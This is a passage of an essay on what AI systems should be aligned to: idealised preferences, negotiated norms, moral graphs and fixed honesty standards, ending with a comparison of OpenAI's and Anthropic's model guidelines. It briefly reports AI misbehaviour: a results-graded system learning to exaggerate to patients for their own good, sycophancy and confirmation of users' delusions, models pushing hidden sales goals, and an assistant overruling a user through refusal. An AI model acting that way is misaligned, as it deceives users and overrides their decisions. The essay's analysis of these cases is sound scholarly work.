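The order in which someone has these experiences can also matter. Rosati opens her paper with choices such as whether to live a religious or a secular life. Suppose Hannah, 25, is thinking of joining a strict religious community. An AI simulates a version of her that lives each kind of life for ten years and then advises her.

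She begins by rating both lives 5 out of 10. Living one of them for ten years raises her rating of it by 3 points and lowers her rating of the other by 3. Living the other for the next ten years shifts her ratings in the opposite direction, but only by 1.5 points each, because her habits and friendships have already formed.

| Order | Stage | Religious life | Secular life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious first | After 10 years | 8 | 2 |
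| Religious first | After 20 years | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Secular first | After 10 years | 2 | 8 |
| Secular first | After 20 years | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Both versions of Hannah have spent ten years in each life, but one rejects secular life and the other religious life. If the second ten years affected her more than the first, she would instead favour the life she tried last. The order would stop mattering only if both periods affected her equally, and then she would rate both lives 5 again and have no advice to give.

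Running the simulation in both orders and averaging the results doesn't help, because each life again scores 5. Wiping her memory after the first ten years doesn't help either. She would then rate each life 8 while living it and 2 while living the other, and when her memories returned she would have two conflicting judgments.

The numbers are invented, and people sometimes leave religious communities after decades or convert late in life. But the example shows that two people can be equally well informed and still disagree because of how they became informed. This is less of a problem when Hannah only has to learn facts. Whether she first learns that the community runs a good school or that it takes its members' savings, she can weigh both facts at the end.

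### Giving past and future selves a say

If no single version of a person has the right view, we could combine several. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that when someone's values change over time, she should evaluate an outcome by a weighted average of the utilities her past, present and future selves assign to it.

Suppose that Hannah was devout at 15 and rated religious life 9 and secular life 3. She now rates both 5, and whichever life she chose, her future self would rate it 8. If her past self gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two get 0.4 each, the scores are:

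- Religious life: 0.2 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.0
- Secular life: 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.8

If Hannah gives her past self no weight, the two lives tie, so her decision depends entirely on whether she owes anything to her 15-year-old self. She may think she does if, at that age, she made sacrifices for a religious life she hoped to lead. But if at 15 she had never met anyone outside her parents' church, her preference may have been adaptive, and she could reasonably give it less weight.

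Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires a single set of weights. This is reasonable for someone making her own decision, because she can choose weights that reflect how she sees her life. It is less helpful for an AI acting on her behalf, because someone has to give it the weights. Averaging also works only if an 8 means the same to each of her selves, which is as hard to establish as whether Ana and Ben care equally about the office temperature.

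Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest combining a person's selves differently, based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's. An AI would simulate versions of her from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another like members of a parliament. No member would have to live every life, so nobody's memory would need wiping. But the members could still look down on her ordinary life and vote to end it. Someone would also have to choose the members carefully if many possible lives led to madness. Detailed simulations of people might also have moral claims.

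They also defend the parliament by distinguishing a definition of a person's good from a method for estimating it. A philosopher who defines a person's good as what her informed self would want has to get every case right, while an AI that uses the parliament to estimate it only has to do well enough. This is a good reply to the stranger objections, such as Sobel's first kisses, but it works less well for Hannah, because her two versions disagree about something as large as how she should spend her life.

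### Why idealise this way?

Someone therefore has to decide how to idealise people. David Enoch argued in 2005 that philosophers who think our desires determine what is good for us have no reason to idealise those desires. According to Sobel, Enoch compares idealising to making a watch more reliable. Replacing the battery makes sense because the real time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if our desires determined what was good for us, idealising them couldn't make them more accurate.

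Sobel replies that the corrections only need to be accurate about the options. In a taste test, experts might have people clean their palates between flavours so that each person knows what the ice creams taste like. The experts needn't believe that any flavour is objectively best. Someone who wants a thing only because he has a false idea of it doesn't, in a sense, want the thing itself.

This justifies telling the gambler about the odds. But Yudkowsky's third change alters people's characters as well as their beliefs. Yudkowsky would ignore Fred's wish to kill Steve because Fred disapproves of hatred and would be horrified by the wish if he hated Steve less. Suppose, though, that Fred also wished he were less squeamish, and that a less squeamish Fred would approve of the murder. The AI would then have to decide which of Fred's wishes about himself to grant first. Most of us would want it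 to reduce the hatred first, because we think the murder is wrong.

The company people keep also affects what they would want. The gambler might decide never to bet again after a year with recovering addicts, but want to learn to play better after a year with professional poker players. Both groups could teach him the odds accurately, so a developer would have to choose which group he should "grow up" with.

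Yudkowsky recognises that programmers can't avoid such choices: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He proposes choosing a procedure that people with very different values could accept. He imagines what he would advise terrorists to do if they were building a superintelligence and feared making a moral mistake. He would want them to extrapolate everyone's wishes, not just their own side's, and he thinks he should follow the same advice.

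That is a good argument for including everyone, but it doesn't determine how far to extrapolate. Yudkowsky suggests that the terrorists would want the AI to extrapolate until everyone accepts Islam, and an atheist could ask it to continue until everyone gives up religion. If each expects further reflection to favour their own side, their agreement to reflect may not last once they see the results.

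Joe Carlsmith long thought that what we should value depends on what an idealised version of us would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he describes problems of circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity" with this view, and doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. Hannah, for example, already needs some values to choose between idealisations, and different idealisations give different answers. She may also have to decide what kind of person to be instead of waiting to find out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferences as something people construct from their reasons and values. If so, an AI that extrapolates someone's preferences may partly be inventing them.

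In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan object that CEV still makes human wishes, however improved, the test of what is right. If idealised people approved of lying to patients for their own good, an AI following CEV would lie to patients. Yudkowsky could reply that a process that really improved people would be unlikely to make them approve of harmful lies. But if we reject any process that leads to the wrong answer, what people would want is no longer our test of what is right.

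### Smaller corrections

These difficulties are much less serious for small corrections. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to order a jacket for a week's hiking in the rain, and picks one she thinks is waterproof, but it is labelled only as shower-resistant. If the assistant points this out and she picks another, it hasn't had to decide how she should live. She already wanted to stay dry, and anyone can check the label. The second jacket also suits her preferences both before and after the correction, so the developer doesn't have to choose between the two sets.

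Yudkowsky's idea of distance helps explain the difference. He calls an extrapolation short if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it. A medium one would take extended education and argument before she agreed, and a long one would be incomprehensible to her. He thinks people who want to help a friend should usually keep to short extrapolations. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky holds an AI to different standards, because it might predict people better and be less tempted to meddle. But someone who distrusts present AI systems could hold them to the rule for friends.

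Short corrections still require some judgement about which facts to mention. A man ordering a burger might want something else if he saw a film of the slaughterhouse or thought about his cholesterol. Brandt's test would make him confront both vividly, but many people would find an assistant that did this at every meal unbearable. A developer could limit the assistant to facts that bear on aims the user has already expressed. That limit would still allow the correction in the jacket example, but would exclude facts that might have given the user a new aim. Even so, deciding whether to mention cholesterol is a much smaller judgement than deciding who a gambler should grow up with.

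An assistant can also ask what a user would want if one of their beliefs were false. For example, a man might ask for help replacing his blood pressure tablets with a supplement. The assistant could ask what he would do if the supplement didn't work. If he says he would keep taking the tablets, the assistant has a reason to show him the evidence. *Position* calls such questions a genuine but partial improvement on ordinary feedback, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers. A man who is certain that the supplement works may not take the question seriously.

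### Asking people to think again

Developers can give people time and information and then ask them again, rather than rely entirely on predictions. One of the best-known attempts at this is America in One Room, which the political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond helped organise in September 2019. It brought 523 registered American voters together for a long weekend. They read balanced briefing materials, discussed policies in small moderated groups and questioned experts from both sides. A control group answered the same survey questions without taking part.

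Some opinions changed a great deal. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come back legally fell from nearly 80% to about 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from about 60% to about 20%.

When Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they had voted. The weekend seems to have had a lasting effect, although votes don't show whether people kept their new opinions about immigration. By contrast, the effect of the AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied mostly faded within months.

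A lasting change isn't necessarily an improvement, since the effects of propaganda can last too. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When participants' choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. This method let participants decide for themselves which of their choices were mistakes. Unlike Hannah's choice, though, the lotteries had stated odds and cash prizes.

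*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* tried something similar with moral questions. A chatbot asked 500 Americans what an AI should consider when responding to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The same participants judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another had become wiser. About 89% thought the resulting map of values was fair, even if it didn't rank their own highest. This method lets people help decide what counts as an improvement, but their approval of it doesn't show that they would make the same judgements a year later.

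None of these studies tested whether the order in which people learn things affects the views they end up with. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants the case for a policy and the other half the case against it, giving each half the opposite case several weeks later, and surveying everyone after a year. If the two halves agreed by then, a developer could be more confident that people had a considered preference to find. If they still disagreed, the developer would have to choose between the views of two groups that had heard the same arguments.

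## Aiming at agreed norms or fixed standards

If two groups hear the same arguments and still disagree, a developer may not learn which group to follow by asking them to reflect again. Some researchers would therefore stop trying to work out what people ideally want and instead give AI systems standards of conduct, as a hospital does for its staff. The systems would serve people's preferences only within those standards. These researchers disagree about where the standards should come from.

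The nurse with the resignation email is a good test of their proposals. Suppose this time she tells the assistant to send it tonight, with the accusation in it. By morning she will wish it hadn't, because she will have lost pay and blamed her manager for a mistake he didn't make.

### Norms that suit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with the standards of its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant might admit that it is unsure what a user wants and not assume that her wishes in one setting carry over to another. When she faces a hard choice, it would inform her without pretending to know which option is better. It would put her values ahead of her immediate requests, let those values change without manipulating them, and respect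 other people. It would still have to learn what each user prefers, but the norms would determine how it uses that knowledge.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by a system negotiate its norms. Their proposal is contractualist, meaning that it justifies rules by the agreement of those who live under them. For example, they suggest giving copyright holders a veto over a model that copies their stories, no matter how many users would enjoy it.

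They also see practical advantages over maximising everyone's preferences at once. A system that tried to do that would have to infer and compare billions of people's wants and then plan for all of them, which is Hayek's problem again. Companies and governments also have little incentive to build a system that is impartial between their own interests and everyone else's. Rules require less of everybody, because people can agree on a standard without agreeing on every detail of how a system works.

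Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, similarly argue that the right target is a set of principles produced by fair processes. They reject two familiar alternatives, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives enough guidance to systems that work in many settings and deal with several parties. They also think these targets have the wrong kind of justification, since neither gives enough weight to the need to justify a system's behavior to the people it affects. The nurse's manager, for example, has a claim not to be falsely accused even though he isn't the assistant's customer, and "helpful and harmless" doesn't settle how to weigh his claim against the nurse's.

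Under norms like these, the assistant would tell the nurse about her notice period and remind her that she usually cares about being fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant might dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger and refuse a direct request to harm others. So the nurse's assistant would probably leave out the accusation and send the rest if she still wanted to resign.

The role of assistant doesn't determine how hard an AI should try to dissuade her. A secretary might ask "Are you sure?" once, a friend might argue for an hour, and a union representative might insist on reading the contract first. An AI assistant does some of what each of them does, and people haven't had long to work out what they expect from it.

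### What if nobody agrees?

People may never agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that disagreement often matters little, because when a system mainly affects its own user, each side can use a system that follows its own rules. When a system could seriously harm outsiders, all sides have some reason to accept at least minimal safety standards. It should also be easier to agree on a rule than on a ranking of every possible outcome. For example, an atheist and a bishop can both accept that an assistant shouldn't read other people's letters.

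These replies work best for rules that almost everybody wants. For other rules, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would agree to if they bargained, since real negotiations are slow and can't cover every case. But someone has to decide who takes part in the imagined bargain, what they know and how much power they have. Employers and staff, for example, will reach a different bargain if the staff can afford to quit. A developer faces much the same choices when predicting what Hannah would want after ten years in a religious community.

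Kazeev and Phan worry about the opposite case, in which people do agree. If everyone negotiating the norms accepts bribery, they may settle on norms that allow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by favouring agreements justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A patient who can't afford the bribe could reasonably reject a norm that lets doctors take one. That seems right, but the norm then fails because it is unreasonable, even if everyone negotiating it agreed to it.

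### Values as what people pay attention to

Edelman and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, with how developers record what people care about. A ranking can show that a woman put her career before her relationships, but not whether she was ambitious or under pressure from others. Written principles such as "be helpful" contain more information but are too open to interpretation. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving him the answers, refusing so that he learns, or explaining only the ideas.

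Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would record why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. They hope such models could separate lasting values from passing wants, represent things people value together, and apply old values to new situations. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

They want institutions to use these models too. Platforms currently translate a user's wish for connection into "daily active users", which investors then translate into quarterly revenue. An assistant that understood a user perfectly could still work against her if its maker earned money from her attention. One of their ideas is an intermediary that bargains for thousands of users and pays the assistant's maker according to how much those users benefit. That would require a measure of benefit that the company couldn't game, which they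 list as an open problem.

The most developed version of the approach is Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define a value as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that isn't merely a means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with a friend, you might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough to talk. Only the second check reflects something you value. They represent each value as a card that lists what a person pays attention to when she chooses by it. "Honesty" becomes several cards, because one person pays attention to how strong her evidence is and another to how the listener might misunderstand her.

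An assistant with the nurse's cards might know that she tries to hear a colleague's side before blaming him, and it could ask whether she has done that. Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant that serves only expressed wants will reinforce momentary impulses, while one that guesses at someone's "true" values may project its own interpretation onto them. So they would let the nurse inspect and contest her cards. But if asked tonight, she might reply that hearing people's side is why she has put up with this ward for so long. The assistant can't tell from the card whether her anger is a lapse or the start of a better judgement.

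### Building a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues chose the 500 Americans in their experiment to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages to a chatbot: one from the Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old son wouldn't do his homework, and one asking what weapons the January 6th rioters had used.

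The chatbot that interviewed them ran on GPT-4. If someone answered with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or asked about a time when the person had lived by it. It then wrote up the answers as a card, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

GPT-4 also wrote stories about fictional people who switched from choosing by one value to choosing by another. Participants read three of these and judged whether the person had become wiser. To count as wiser, the person had to no longer need the old value because the new one clarified what really mattered about it or balanced it against other concerns. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the median participant took 15 minutes.

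To find the winning values, they used PageRank, the method behind Google's early search rankings. It works as if someone kept following arrows from one value to the next and sometimes jumped to a value at random. A value's score is the share of her time she spends there. Suppose the homework question produced four values, and participants judged listening to the boy wiser than both enforcing rules and offering rewards. They also judged helping him manage his own time wiser than listening. If she follows an arrow 85% of the time whenever there is one, the scores are:

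| Value | Arrows pointing to it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing rules | 0 | 12.5% |
| Offering rewards | 0 | 12.5% |
| Listening to him | 2 | 33.8% |
| Helping him manage his own time | 1 | 41.2% |

Counting arrows would rank listening first, but PageRank ranks the value that improves on it higher. An unusual but better idea can therefore win without beating every rival directly, but a single comparison can also decide the result. If 500 people each judged three stories, they made 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 on average for each of the 100 arrows.

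The method is supposed to find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. Klingefjord and colleagues checked this with the abortion question, treating women who had considered an abortion as the experts. The most common value in 60 relevant conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of them. As more judgements came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one value on one question, and Americans in general may like autonomy whatever their experience of abortion.

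Participants mostly liked the process. About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70% said they had learned something about others' values. The 89% who thought the result fair were judging where their own value had ended up, after seeing one neighbouring value that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. The process also scored higher on questions about legitimacy than one in which people proposed and voted on statements. Anthropic and its collaborators had used that kind of process to draft principles for an AI, some of which were hard to apply, such as "The AI should be fun."

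It is less clear whether participants found wiser values, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. People may have agreed because the story was well told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They could test it by giving half the participants a story in which the same person makes the opposite change. If both groups said the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling. They also didn't train a model on the graph, so the paper doesn't show how an assistant built this way would behave.

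### Does the format impose values of its own?

A critic could say that researchers who decide what counts as a value also decide what people may care about. Edelman and colleagues reply that a thick model is like a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but lets people say nearly anything.

The experiment gives some support to this reply. Participants who began with ideological answers were as likely as the others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about. But the format does seem to change some values. Edelman and colleagues describe participants whose first answer was, in effect, "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible." On reflection, these participants considered things like whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. An assistant could follow that card exactly and never mention that the Bible forbids anything. If a participant cares most about obeying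 God for its own sake, and not as a way of getting good advice, the card has left that out.

The grammar is still looser than a list of approved values, and people can disagree about a great deal within it. It works least well for people who value a rule because of who gave it.

### A floor of fixed standards

Kazeev and Phan want part of the alignment target to be independent of what anyone values. They borrow from constrained optimisation, in which a system maximises an objective while staying within fixed constraints. Their objective is competence, which they describe as tracking reality well enough to solve the user's actual problem. Their constraints are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and people's preferences matter only once these are met. An assistant can then adapt its language and manners to the user, as well as its advice on questions that no outside test settles, such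 as whether to put family or career first.

Kazeev and Phan choose these standards because developers can test each against something other than approval. Developers can check whether a forecast came true, whether a business plan produced a business, and whether a model's stated confidence matches the probabilities it assigns internally. For lawfulness, they can check whether rules apply predictably and to everyone. Kazeev and Phan would publish the floor, give reasons for it, and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge it.

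### Why honesty has to be a constraint

The obvious way to avoid flattery is to grade a system on results instead of approval. Kazeev and Phan favour this, but they warn that a system graded only on results could learn to deceive people for their own good, because people often do better with slightly inflated beliefs about themselves and their prospects. A patient who overestimates a treatment is more likely to keep taking it, and a runner who overestimates her chances may train harder.

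Suppose 60 out of 100 patients finish a course of tablets when an assistant tells them truthfully how well it works, and 75 finish when the assistant exaggerates. If the system earns a point for each patient who finishes, it will learn to exaggerate. A developer could deduct 10 points for exaggerating, but that would leave 65, still more than 60. With a deduction of 20 points, honesty would score higher in this case, but not if exaggeration persuaded 90 patients to finish. A large enough benefit will outweigh any fixed penalty. A constraint rules out exaggeration, so the system has to look for the best honest way to encourage patients.

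Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and this kind of paternalism mirror images, because one deceives people to win their approval and the other deceives them to improve their lives. The nurse's assistant couldn't pretend that the email had failed to send, even if that would save her job. It also couldn't write the false accusation, if that is like making up a customer testimonial, which they forbid. (They do allow it to write a persuasive sales pitch, because they think people would abandon an assistant that refused.)

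The constraint still leaves room for paternalism. An assistant may use framing, emphasis and timing as an honest doctor would. It could tell the nurse about the lost pay first, in detail, and mention last that she is free to leave. But Kazeev and Phan also count "strategically incomplete" answers as dishonest when they are meant to win approval, so the line between emphasis and dishonesty isn't sharp.

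The assistant could also refuse. They treat refusal as a fallback that always satisfies the constraints but makes the system do less well on its objective. But if a developer measures success by whether the nurse is better off in three months, refusing to send the email could score higher than sending it, and the assistant would be overruling her while being honest about it.

Their best reply is that the user's goal determines which outcome to measure. If she wants to leave her job, an assistant that keeps her in it has failed. But she also wants her pay, a fair reputation and, tonight, revenge. Deciding which goal counts means choosing between her instructions, her intentions and her informed preferences, which brings back the original choice among the targets on Gabriel's list.

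### What the floor leaves open

Critics might also object that the floor is itself a product of modern Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from some tradition. They answer that the kind of target is what matters, since accuracy can be judged against reality in a way that opinions about gender roles cannot.

That is a good defence of accuracy, but it is less convincing for the floor as a whole, because Kazeev and Phan also expect the floor to stop AI from endorsing practices such as domestic violence and caste segregation. By their own figures, parents may lawfully hit their children at home in over 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. In those places, lawfulness gives an assistant no reason to oppose hitting children and might give it a reason to support laws against same-sex activity. They reply that lawfulness means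 predictable, uniform rules and not obedience to every statute, but a country can enforce a cruel law predictably and uniformly.

Accuracy and competence do more, because they let the floor support a moral judgement with facts, but someone still has to make that judgement. An accurate assistant has to tell a parent that hitting children is linked to harm, and a competent one can suggest something that works better. But the assistant will advise against hitting only if the child's health is part of the outcome it is trying to improve, and a parent whose goal is obedience might not include that.

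### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the two best-known documents of this kind, combine all three approaches. Both describe a role, give reasons for some of its norms, and set limits that users can't remove. Both companies revise their texts; the table compares the late 2025 version of the Model Spec with the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026.

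| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| User autonomy | Point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's wider goals, then respect her decision | Respect her right to decide about her own life, and usually favour her autonomy when a lawful activity endangers only her |
| Flattery | Don't flatter her or always agree, and don't change the facts to suit how she phrases a question | Avoid sycophancy and even white lies |
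| Engagement | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant | Be engaging only as a trusted friend is, and don't foster reliance she wouldn't endorse on reflection |
| Long-term interests | Mostly treated as part of her own broader goals | Give weight to her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests |
| Overriding a request | Rules at the top of the chain of command, including bans on enabling self-harm or catastrophic harm to others | A short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons, and otherwise a judgement about costs and benefits |

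Both companies would probably want the assistant to warn the nurse and then let her resign. They differ more in how they would justify this. OpenAI relies more on who has the authority to give an instruction, while Anthropic asks Claude to judge what would help. Anthropic's approach makes it easier for Claude to notice that resigning would hurt her, but also easier for it to misjudge this.

These texts state what the companies intend, but models don't always comply. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and Claude was still confirming some users' delusions a month before Anthropic published its new constitution. When Jiang and colleagues tested 15 newer models, GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed a hidden sales goal, but the other 14 did worse. Their study and Cheng and colleagues' both measured behaviour that the companies'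 documents discourage, though neither set out to grade models against those documents.

Edelman and colleagues would expect problems like these, because they classify both the Model Spec and Anthropic's use of written principles as unstructured text. When a system guided by such text does harm, they argue, it is hard to tell which principle it misread, and adding a sentence to fix the problem may have unexpected effects elsewhere. Explaining the reasons for a principle, as Anthropic now does at length, should help a model interpret it. But it doesn't let an outsider trace a particular answer back to a particular principle. Klingefjord and colleagues claim this traceability as one of the moral graph's advantages.

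### Preferences about rules

All of these proposals still depend on what some people want. Stakeholders negotiate norms according to their interests and convictions. Participants in the moral graph vote on which values are wiser. Kazeev and Phan can test accuracy against reality, but that test can't show that accuracy should rank above comfort. They defend their floor partly by saying that people aspire to it when they think about the AI they would want to encounter, so it looks a lot like an informed preference. Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the user would endorse it on reflection, which is also an informed preference.

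Asking people which rules assistants should follow, rather than which answers they prefer, changes what they are choosing between. Take the woman who asks an assistant about a quarrel with her sister, and suppose her sister asks one too. Each would give a thumbs-up to an answer that took her side. But if they had to choose one rule for both assistants, they would have to weigh the pleasure of being flattered against the difficulty of dealing with someone else who has been flattered, which they don't have to do when rating single answers.

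People also choose rules when they are calmer. The nurse might agree in advance that an assistant should wait until morning to send any resignation she writes after midnight, and it is hard to call a rule paternalistic when she chose it herself. Rules also come with reasons that others can challenge. A falsely accused manager can object to a published norm, but not to a reward model's score for an email he has never seen.

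The move also has drawbacks. A rule can't cover everything a person knows about her own case, such as the nurse's habit of writing furious drafts to calm down. A mistaken rule affects everyone at once, and a single set of rules is a better target for manipulation than millions of separate choices. Klingefjord and colleagues expect people to try to influence such targets with money, rhetoric or hacking.

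Choosing rules also brings back preferences about other people's lives, which Ronald Dworkin wanted to leave out. Someone rating an answer to her own question can consider only what she wants from it, but if she votes on how every assistant should answer questions about same-sex relationships, she is mostly deciding what other people will hear. A process for choosing norms can't leave these preferences out, since a norm is a decision about how to treat everyone. It can only limit what the vote may decide, for example by protecting a gay teenager's access to honest answers whatever the majority prefers. Someone has to set that limit before the vote and defend it to the people who would have voted against it.
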